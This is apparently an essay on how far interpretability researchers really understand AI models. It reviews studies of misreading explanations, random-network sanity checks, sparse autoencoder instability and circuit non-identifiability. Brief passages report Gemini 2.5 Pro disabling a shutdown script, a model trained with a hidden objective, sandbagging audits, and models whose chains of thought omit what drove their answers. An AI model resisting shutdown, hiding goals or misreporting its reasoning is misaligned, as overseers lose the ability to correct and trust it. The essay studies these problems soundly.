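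In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, Wilson and Marsh found that participants' ratings of their own understanding fell further when they felt that their explanation was incomplete, and when it contained fewer causal links. People who write a thin explanation therefore seem to lose more confidence than people who write a full one. This should help people distinguish what they understand from what they don't, provided that fuller explanations are also more accurate, but a person can write a long chain of causes that is entirely wrong.

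### What people read into explanations of AI models

People can also overestimate how much an explanation from somebody else covers. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study that tested for this mistake in 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The study used simple AI systems that predicted a person's risk of a disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index.

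Every participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease. Each explanation came with two statements, which participants had to mark as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement. The other was about something the explanation left out, so the right answer was always "impossible to infer".

| Explanation | What it told participants | What it left out | Correct on what it told them (%) |
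|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How the prediction changes as two of the measurements change | How important those two measurements are | 85 |
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each measurement overall | How a measurement influences a particular prediction | 68 |
| Counterfactual | A change in the measurements that would change the prediction | How important those measurements are | 53 |
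| Model architecture | The complete structure of the model | The combined effect of several measurements | 50 |

Guessing among the three options would give the right answer a third of the time. Participants did better than this on what the explanations told them. On what the explanations left out, they did best with counterfactuals out of the four kinds of explanation, and even there only 39 per cent correctly answered that they could not infer the statement. The average participant chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight answers, although it was correct for four.

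Participants often read too much into a chart of feature importance, which showed how much the model relied on each measurement. Many accepted or rejected a claim that raising a patient's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, but the chart didn't show whether raising a measurement would raise or lower the risk. People could similarly misread a diagram of a circuit in a language model. If it shows six components that contribute to a refusal, they may conclude that no others do, even if the researchers only looked for the strongest six.

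Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the ones they misread most, but their data support this less firmly than their title suggests. Participants found the decision surface and feature importance easiest to understand, and found model architecture hard. Yet in the main statistical analysis, neither of the two easy explanations led to significantly more errors about missing information than model architecture did. Most of the contrast comes from counterfactuals, which were hard to follow but misled people least. The study compared only four kinds of explanation, so a contrast that depends mostly on one of them is weak evidence for a general rule.

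Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On questions about information the explanation contained, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered wrongly, for all four kinds of explanation. On questions about information the explanation left out, people who answered correctly were less confident, though this difference was statistically significant only for the feature importance and model architecture explanations.

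If we treat the ratings as percentages, we can also estimate the bias. On what the explanations told people, average confidence was 72 per cent and average accuracy was 64 per cent, so people were overconfident by about 8 points. On missing information, confidence was 67 per cent and accuracy was below 39 per cent, a gap of at least 27 points. People were slightly less confident on the harder statements, but their confidence fell far less than their accuracy.

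Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average, 1.95 times against 1.88. This weakens but does not rule out the objection that people who choose "cannot infer" will report less confidence because the answer sounds like an admission of doubt. The participants with the best scores were also no more confident overall than those with the worst, so a manager who knew only their average confidence could not have picked out the people who understood most.

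Chromik and colleagues had earlier studied explanations that divide a single prediction into contributions from each measurement. According to Xuan and colleagues, people in that study drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of individual predictions, and overestimated how much they had learned. People could overestimate their understanding of a large language model far more, because each explanation covers only one of the enormous variety of answers the model can produce.

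### Reading a chain of thought

Users of language models see chains of thought more often than any other explanation. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influence later ones, which is a narrower question than whether the text reports what produced the answer.

To find out which sentences in a chain of thought influenced a later sentence, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. The model always chose its most probable next word, so the change could not be due to chance. Another language model judged whether the meaning had changed, and the researchers checked 200 of these judgements by hand.

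The experiment used two models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen-3, on fifteen school maths problems that both could solve. The readers were 80 native English speakers with university degrees, who received bonuses for high scores. Each answered 50 questions. In each question, they saw a target sentence and had to choose the only one of four earlier sentences that had influenced it. As a hint, they also saw how the target sentence would have begun without the influential one.

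The readers answered 29 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent. People who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right. Those with a background in science or technology did no better than the rest. The 68 readers who already knew about chains of thought averaged 29 per cent, and the other 12 averaged 30 per cent.

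The average combines two quite different results. The readers got 38 per cent right on text from DeepSeek-R1 but only 21 per cent on text from Qwen-3, which is worse than the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. They must therefore have had a wrong idea of how Qwen-3's sentences depended on each other.

Levy and colleagues also asked readers how well they expected to do, on a five-point scale. Expectations had no significant relation to scores (correlation −0.09), so there is no sign that readers could tell whether they would do better or worse than others. But almost everyone did badly, and small differences are hard to predict. If all 80 readers had guessed every answer, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the actual figure was 8.6. Bias cannot be calculated, because a rating from one to five has no fixed equivalent in percentage points.

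Agreement between readers was not a useful sign that they were right either. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of readers chose the same sentence, far more than chance would produce. The most popular answer to these questions was right 40 per cent of the time according to the paper's main text, or 42 per cent according to its abstract. When Levy and colleagues included questions with as little as 30 per cent agreement, the most popular answer was still right 40 per cent of the time. It was thus right more often than the average reader, but strong agreement did not make it more likely to be right. If everyone on a safety team reads a chain of thought the same way, this study gives them little reason to be more confident in that reading.

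But the test may be harsher than it looks. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how far he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence that influenced it is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". When the researchers deleted this remark, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". The deletion changed what the model wrote next, but may not have changed how it worked out the distance.

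The opposite can also happen. If the prompt and several sentences all mention 60 metres, deleting one of those sentences may change nothing, even though the solution depends on the number. So a reader could follow the solution perfectly and still fail the test. The experiment showed only that readers could not predict how the model would respond to a small change in its own text. Most accounts of understanding require an ability of this sort, but someone who reads a chain of thought to see whether a model is planning to deceive its users needs a different one, which Levy and colleagues did not test.

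They recommend investigating a chain of thought rather than accepting it as an explanation. The researchers who studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script did roughly this when they changed the instructions to test what its chain of thought suggested.

### Whether scientists judge themselves better

None of these experiments tested interpretability researchers on the models they study. Most participants were online volunteers, and researchers who work on a model for months have knowledge and tools that volunteers lack. We can't tell from these studies whether these researchers overestimate their understanding, or by how much.

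Limited evidence suggests that expertise does not remove the problem. *Understanding, fast and shallow* mentions reports of the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people with a technical background scored slightly higher on what the explanations told them (2.7 out of 4, against 2.5 for the others), but were not significantly better at noticing what was missing. Only 61 participants had such a background, though, and few of them can have been specialists, since just seven people in the whole study claimed even moderate knowledge of machine learning.

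The rest of the case rests on argument rather than experiments. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, writes that laypeople's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and that on recent views scientists may not be so different. Ylikoski gives five reasons to expect scientists to overestimate their own understanding. They have no expert's answer to check theirs against, and they depend on colleagues, both of which are also true of people at AI companies. Scientists also think with the same minds as everybody else, pay little attention to how they explain things, and tend to judge theories by what they hope to get from them.

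He supports the point about attention by noting that journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. Authors often leave their explanations vague and put them in the discussion section. Students also have no formal training in explanation and learn it as they go. Interpretability is perhaps a partial exception, since the field produces explanations and researchers have begun to develop tests for them.

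His point about hope seems particularly relevant to a young field. Scientists mostly evaluate a theory when deciding what to work on next. A researcher deciding whether to spend a year on sparse autoencoders has to guess what they will reveal. If she is optimistic, she may start to credit the method with understanding it has not yet provided.

Ylikoski also describes ways in which scientists might misjudge their own understanding. People look for explanations of surprising events, so they may assume that they already understand ordinary ones. An engineer may spend days on one strange refusal and never ask why the model answered the previous thousand questions sensibly, though she may be no more able to explain those answers. Scientists may also confuse understanding a theory with understanding what the theory is about. Someone who has worked hard to master the mathematics of a sparse autoencoder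 may understand the autoencoder but not the language model.

He presents all this as hypotheses and says he found little relevant research on scientists. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) make the bolder claim that scientists most often believe they understand more than they do. They argue from examples and don't measure how often this happens. In one very good example, someone asked Newton in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the answer correctly, but his verbal explanation of why it was correct would have led to wrong answers if the problem had been slightly different.

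Newton's contemporaries could have exposed the mistake by slightly changing the problem and applying his explanation again. People can test an explanation of a language model's behaviour the same way, using new prompts similar to the ones it was meant to explain. Shiffrin and colleagues add that scientists are especially likely to overrate their understanding when they have a mathematical or computer model that predicts well, because successful predictions make people feel that they know the cause.

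Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, agrees that every scientific explanation is incomplete, but asks whether it follows that scientists generally suffer from illusions of understanding. It doesn't seem to, because a researcher who understands a model only shallowly and says so has no illusion about it. Showing that interpretability researchers are overconfident would require measuring both what they claim and what they know.

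### What improves self-assessment

The easiest remedy for overestimating one's understanding of something is to try to explain it. On average, this lowers people's ratings of their understanding by more than asking them twice does. It can also improve their understanding. Meyers and colleagues cite research in which people often learned more by explaining material than by rereading it. The main weakness is that people also become less confident about things they do understand.

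Explanations from other people can help too. Xuan and colleagues review a study by Cheng and colleagues of an algorithm for university admissions. Participants understood the algorithm better when they had an interactive explanation, or one that revealed the algorithm's inner workings. Revealing the inner workings did not increase their sense of how well they understood the algorithm, perhaps because there was so much information, so anyone who was overconfident before would have become less so. Xuan and colleagues also review a study by Bove and colleagues, in which people who saw several counterfactual examples understood more and were more satisfied. The experiments on misreading therefore do not show that people are better off without explanations.

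To reduce misreading, Xuan and colleagues suggest that explanations should come with a statement of their limits, or with other explanations that fill the gaps. For example, a chart of feature importance could include a note that it does not show whether a measurement raises or lowers the risk. They did not test whether this works. It seems likely to help with mistakes that designers can foresee, but such a note is hard to write for a language model, because the people who produce the explanation may not know what it leaves out.

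Ylikoski advises scientists to make their explanations more explicit. A researcher can specify what she is explaining by naming a contrasting case. For example, she can ask why a chatbot refused a father's question about a dangerous dose of paracetamol but answered one about the maximum safe dose, rather than asking only why it refused. Caution about medicine would not explain the difference, because both questions are about medicine. She can also try to write the explanation as an argument in which the behaviour follows from stated premises. This exposes assumptions she had not noticed, but it will not catch circular reasoning or vague terms used in place of a missing part of the mechanism.

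He isn't optimistic that such habits will make people's sense of understanding reliable. Research on reading shows that people's judgement of whether they have understood a text is hard to improve, and judging an explanation is probably harder. But a researcher who has written down her explanation depends less on that feeling, because colleagues can examine what she wrote.

Heck recommends formal modelling and preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they see the results. The advice to use formal models and Shiffrin and colleagues' warning about models that predict well can both be right, though they appear to conflict. A precise model makes failed predictions easy to detect, which helps a researcher who looks for them, but a run of successful predictions can persuade her that she knows more about causes than she does.

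An interpretability team could measure its own judgement in a similar way. Before disabling a component, each researcher would write down what she expects the model to do and how confident she is, from 0 to 100 per cent. After fifty predictions, her bias would be her average confidence minus her success rate. The team could also check whether she had been more confident in the predictions that came true, and whether the most confident researchers were the most accurate. This would deal with two of the causes that Keil proposed, because the researchers would commit themselves often and know in advance what counted as success. They would learn how well they predict the effects of their own experiments, but they would still need to check whether the explanations behind their predictions were correct. Newton, for example, got the right answer about the dice from a calculation that his explanation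 did not describe.

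## Tests of whether explanations of AI systems are correct and unique

An interpretability researcher can predict correctly from a wrong explanation, as Newton did with his dice. To find out whether her explanation of a model is correct, she has to test the explanation itself or the method she used to find it. Researchers have no answer key for the model, so they try their methods on networks that have learned nothing and on systems whose workings they already know. They also check explanations against new texts and against what happens when they alter the model. Even if an explanation passes these tests, other explanations may pass them too.

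### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the photographs. This happened because the analysis checked many places without correcting for the number of checks. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a thousand checks will produce about fifty false alarms.

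*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has a similar problem, because several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. An early example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined how a network classified it. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Some kinds of map hardly changed and still outlined the object in the photograph. Since the network could no longer recognise anything, these maps could not have been showing what it had learned. Other kinds did change, and so passed the test.

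Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and of copies with random weights. They picked 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most. They then gave the language model passages with certain words marked, and it had to use the description to judge whether those were the words that activated the feature.

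The researchers scored these judgements by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of words, with new noise each time a word appeared. With the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the noise control fell to near chance. With the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

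A random network can have features that are easy to describe because it starts from a fixed list of numbers for each word, called an embedding, and scrambles a given word's numbers in roughly the same way each time. In an untrained network, for example, one feature responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract matters. Most features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few words.

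The experiment is therefore evidence against using the average score as proof, but much weaker evidence against the features themselves. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders miss what trained models have learned. They also mention earlier work in which such scores did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones, and a study in which autoencoders extracted far more information about chess from trained networks than from random ones.

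In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, they chose every feature's characteristic pattern at random and never changed it. In another, training could adjust the patterns, but each had to stay near its random starting point. In a third, they fixed at random which activations each feature would respond to. They compared these versions with ordinary autoencoders on four common tests, using Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google.

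| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a description when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, researchers might copy some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a perfect edit, the model would output that Paris is in Japan but that Parisians still speak French.

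These close scores come mostly from the version in which training could move the patterns within a fairly loose limit. Gemma's activations at this point are lists of 2,304 numbers. In a space that large, two random directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Each pattern had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of up to about 0.6 with whatever direction training favoured. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the patterns completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and fact editing to around 0.6, so learning does affect the scores on both tests.

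The concept test is harder to defend because completely fixed random patterns did as well on it as the ordinary autoencoder in at least one setting. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one is likely to match any given concept by chance.

A better use of random networks is to measure how much training added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on *B* random ones, and calculating

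*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

where *k* is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. If 30 out of 100 do, *p* is about 0.31 and the result could easily be an artefact. If none does, *p* is about 0.01.

The paper applies this to probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, distinguished positive from negative film reviews better than chance. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random copies of BERT, although later layers showed an upward trend. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random copies only in BERT's middle layers.

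The trained network did better in a third experiment, in which probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. This comparison showed that the model had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

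Even this result does not show that the model uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles for what researchers may conclude from each kind of result, including that a network does not necessarily use the information people can read from it. The paper cites research on human vision in which scientists could read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. To show that the Pythia model uses its geographic information, researchers would have to change that information and see whether the model's answers about places changed accordingly.

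### Systems whose workings are known

Tests on random networks can reveal a method's false positives, but to learn whether it finds what is there, researchers need a system they already understand. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording took a simulated microprocessor of the kind that ran early video games and studied it as neuroscientists study a brain. In one experiment, they disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start.

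Some of the microprocessor's transistors were needed for only one game. A scientist who knew nothing about computers might have named one of them the Donkey Kong transistor. But transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding numbers, that any program may use. A researcher who disables a component of a language model, finds that the model stops refusing requests, and names it the refusal component could be making the same mistake. A microprocessor differs from a trained network in many ways, so the experiment cannot show how common this mistake is in interpretability.

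Researchers can also build neural networks with known workings. Tracr, a program from DeepMind, translates a short piece of code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Researchers can then check a proposed circuit for that network against the code.

Korznikov and colleagues planted known features, rather than a program, in artificial activations. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 patterns from a set of 3,200. They then trained four autoencoder designs on these lists under favorable conditions, including the correct total number of features and the correct number active at once.

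When all the patterns were equally common, three of the four designs accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the patterns. One found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which strictly limits how many features can be active for each list, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some patterns were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the patterns and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

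Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The bias towards common patterns is a particular problem for safety research, because the patterns an autoencoder is most likely to miss would include those for things a model rarely does, such as deceiving its users.

The outcome also depends on how many patterns there are relative to the length of the lists that contain them. Heap and colleagues planted 512 patterns in lists of 256 numbers, and a standard autoencoder recovered them almost perfectly as long as it had enough features and the penalty on active features was in the right range. Their test had two patterns per number, while Korznikov and colleagues' test had 32. Nobody knows this ratio for a real language model. The patterns in Korznikov and colleagues' test also occurred independently, whereas real concepts tend to occur together.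 Korznikov and colleagues expect recovery to be harder with more realistic data.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested investigators as well as their methods. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model for anything concerning. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, did not find it.

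This is one of the better results for interpretability, because the teams had to give answers that could be checked. But the organisers had planted what the teams were looking for, and the training data contained traces of it. An outside auditor may have no training data to search, and has to consider that there may be nothing to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later used the same format to study sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could.

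### New texts and interventions

A description of a feature or neuron may depend on which texts researchers examined. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT often shared an obvious theme, but that the theme changed when they searched a different collection of texts. Someone who saw only one collection would have found its theme convincing.

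A description should therefore predict when the feature will be active in texts that nobody used to write it. The classic automated score, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks this with a language model that simulates the activity from the description. If *aᵢ* is the real activation on the *i*-th word and *sᵢ* the simulated one, the score is their correlation:

*ρ* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²]

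where *ā* and *s̄* are the averages. A perfect simulation scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0.

For example, a feature might have activations of 0, 6, 0, 0 and 4 on the text "The judge read the verdict". Someone has described it as "mentions of judges", so the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The products in the numerator add up to 40, and the two sums of squares are 32 and 80, so the score is 40/√2,560, or about 0.79. The score is high even though the description misses one of the two words that activate the feature. A user who relied on the description to find every text about court cases would miss many of them.

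Simulating every activation takes a lot of computation, so researchers now often use simpler tests. Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model each description along with 100 texts, half of which activated the feature, and counted how often it sorted them correctly. All of these scores measure whether a description predicts when a feature is active, not what the model does when the feature is active.

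To find out whether particular activations affect a model's output, researchers change them. In activation patching, they run the model on one text, copy some of its activations and insert them while the model processes another text. If inserting activations from "Tokyo" makes the model say that Paris is in Japan, those activations affect where the model places cities.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching part of a model's activations can switch on a pathway that is dormant during normal operation. If the output then changes as researchers predicted, they may wrongly conclude that they have found the mechanism the model usually uses.

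According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), researchers whose method Makelov had warned about replied that their explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. Both sides can be right, because a dormant pathway is enough for someone who wants to change the model's output, but not for someone who wants to know how the model produces that output when nobody interferes.

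Interventions can also miss a component that matters, because other parts may compensate for its loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches. When scientists temporarily silenced one brain region, the birds immediately stopped singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that depended on the silenced one. The result of an intervention on a brain or a model reflects how the rest of the system responds, as well as what the target was doing.

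Hu and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a component matters from the claim that it has a particular role. If removing a component stops a chatbot from refusing questions about dangerous doses, the component might detect danger, or it might turn a detection made elsewhere into a refusal. They advise working out where the predictions of the two accounts differ. Here, removing the component should also make the model worse at sorting questions into dangerous and harmless ones if the component detects danger, but not if it only turns detection into refusal.

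Hu and colleagues note that the results of activation patching can also vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which measure they use to score the effect. If a circuit appears under one reasonable choice but disappears under another, researchers should not report it as simply "the circuit" for a behaviour.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

An alternative is to read the model's chain of thought, but Levy and colleagues found that readers are poor at judging which of its sentences influence later ones. Even a reader who judged this perfectly would be misled if the text did not report what produced the answer.

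Researchers rarely know the real reason for a model's answer, so they introduce one themselves. They ask the model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model chooses C only when the hint is there, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used a subtler hint. They showed models example questions in which the first option was always correct. The models became more likely to choose the first option on a new question, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but the results show that a long and careful-looking chain of thought can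 leave out what determined the answer.

Another kind of test alters a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. On some tasks the answer often changed, so the models were relying on what they had written. On other tasks the answer stayed the same, which suggests that it depended little on the written reasoning.

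Neither test shows that chains of thought are useless for monitoring. The hints affected questions that a model could answer without writing much down. When a model can't do a task without intermediate text, that text must contain some of the reasoning, so a monitor has a better chance of seeing it. However, a model that passes both tests may still leave other influences out of its chain of thought, because researchers can only check for the ones they thought to plant.

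Some newer models do their intermediate steps in activations instead of words, so people cannot read them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies that question proposed explanations of these steps, because the steps often do not cause the models' answers.

### When several explanations pass

Two explanations that contradict each other can also give the same correct prediction. The standard small example is "exclusive or", a rule that takes two inputs, A and B, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and another is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The table shows the intermediate steps of both.

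| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give 0, 1, 1, 0, so nobody can tell from the outputs which one a network uses. An intervention can help. For example, a network might have two internal units, each carrying one intermediate step. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0. If the network uses the first formula, the unit for "A and B" keeps the output at 0, so switching it off changes the output to 1. If the network uses the second formula, both units are already at 0, so switching either one off changes nothing.

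Whether switching off units distinguishes the two networks depends on the input. When A is 1 and B is 0, switching off "A or B" in the first network or "A and not B" in the second changes the output from 1 to 0, and switching off the other unit has no effect in either. A researcher who tried only this input would see the same results from both networks and could defend whichever formula she thought of first.

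Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence singles it out from its rivals. Méloux and colleagues tested whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They trained a network to compute exclusive or. It had two layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output, which made it small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

They ran each circuit by itself and kept the 85 that still computed the exclusive-or function perfectly. For each, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logical steps that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found about 536 such explanations per circuit on average, more than 45,000 in total.

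They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two formulas for exclusive or and searching for groups of neurons that could be carrying the intermediate steps. In an intervention test, they replaced each group's activity with activity from a run on different inputs. A group counted as a match only if the output changed exactly as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

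In the imaginary network, a single intervention was enough to decide between two formulas. Real neurons are harder to interpret because their activity comes in degrees. A neuron that adds its inputs produces 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four cases. A researcher who treats everything above 0 as "on" would interpret it as "A or B", and one who treats only 2 as "on" would interpret it as "A and B". A network may also have more neurons than it needs, so that the same step occurs in several places.

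The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased each of the two layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number that started from formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one explanation that started from circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one that started from formulas.

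In these figures, Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in two different places as two explanations. The difference in location matters to someone who wants to edit the network, but perhaps not to someone who only wants to know its method. Many of the circuits may also differ only in spare connections. But the counts are too low in some respects, because the researchers did not search for every kind of explanation.

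It is uncertain how far the result extends to language models. The problem also occurs in networks with more than a dozen neurons. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. But networks that had to learn several rules at once had fewer explanations for each, at least up to four rules, presumably because they had less spare capacity. A language model has to learn far more, which might reduce the ambiguity, though nobody has shown that it does.

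*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses an even simpler case to show both the problem and a remedy. A network copies its input into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests a circuit by disabling everything outside it. Each unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so do both together. A researcher who prefers simple explanations would reject the circuit containing both units, which is the only complete one, and could not choose between the other two.

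The remedy is to run more experiments on the network. If the researcher sets the first unit to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if only the second unit mattered. The opposite experiment refutes the claim that only the first unit matters, which leaves only the complete explanation.

The paper states the general idea as a formula. An explanation *e* answers questions *q* about the network, including questions about interventions, and its error is

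*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer *e* gives)

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. If at least one candidate answers every question perfectly, adding questions can remove rivals but never create new ones. A researcher who reports a circuit should therefore specify which questions she asked, and if several circuits did equally well she should report all of them.

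Neuroscientists have used the same approach on real brains. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which mice had to briefly remember a planned movement. Activity in both halves of the brain reflected the plan, so each half might have kept its own copy or the two might have depended on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered afterward, but it did not recover when they silenced both. Evidently, either half could keep the plan and restore it in the other, which no single experiment would have shown. In a large language model, the hard part is knowing which combinations of components to try.

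Some people may not mind having several explanations of the same system. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but always make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this case and accept that explanations may only need to help people predict or control a system.

But the two formulations of mechanics agree in every case, while two explanations of a network may agree only in the cases tested so far. The rival exclusive-or formulas gave different answers once someone switched off a unit. A safety team has the same problem when further training changes a model or users make unfamiliar requests. If two explanations of a refusal fit all the evidence but only one implies that the model will still refuse next month, the team does not yet know whether it will.

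### Features that change between runs

The individual features found by sparse autoencoders are not identifiable either. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can find different features in the same activations. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known problems. If a feature named "deception" appears in one run but not the next, it is hard to argue that it is one of the model's own concepts.

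*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders from many training runs, across several models, layers and designs. The features that kept reappearing carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features each had little effect and tended to respond to rare, superficial details of the text.

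The unstable features were more than noise, though, because they tended to lie in the same subspaces, meaning the same limited sets of directions, from one run to the next. Two surveyors could map the same flat field using different axes, one pair pointing north and east and the other north-east and south-east. They would give a tree different coordinates but agree about where the field was and how far the tree stood from the gate. Similarly, different runs of an autoencoder seem to find the same subspaces but different directions within them.

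This lets researchers say with some confidence that a model stores information in a certain region of its activations. They can say with less confidence that a particular direction in that region stands for a particular concept, which is the claim they usually want to make. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from different runs to build autoencoders that were more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well. A stable method can still make the same mistake every time, but an explanation that changes with the random starting point is not yet worth testing for correctness.

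Hu and colleagues conclude from this result that researchers should treat the choice of what to study, whether a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a larger pattern of activity, as a hypothesis, and revise it when something at another level proves more stable. They cite studies of language models in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. For a company that replaces its models every few months, knowledge of such an algorithm would stay useful longer than a list of components, although the company would have to check that each new model still used the algorithm.

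## How developers' predictions about their own models have turned out

When a company releases a model, people outside the company find out whether its developers were right about it. This is a useful test of the developers' understanding, because someone who understands a system should foresee at least some of what it will do, and the developers can't choose all the situations in which people will use it.

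Developers have to write down their predictions before they know the outcome, though, to show whether they expected it. Afterward, a loose story about training, like the earlier one about caution and helpfulness, will fit whatever happened, and hindsight will make an engineer feel that she expected it.

### Forecasts of scores

Developers have been most successful at predicting numbers. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes how it accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a scaling law to the losses of smaller models, which used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run.

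Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also recorded forecasts of how often it would solve programming problems of varying difficulty. Most of these were about right, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Some abilities were harder to predict. Larger models had tended to do worse on a task that involved judging whether a bet had been worth taking, regardless of its result, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

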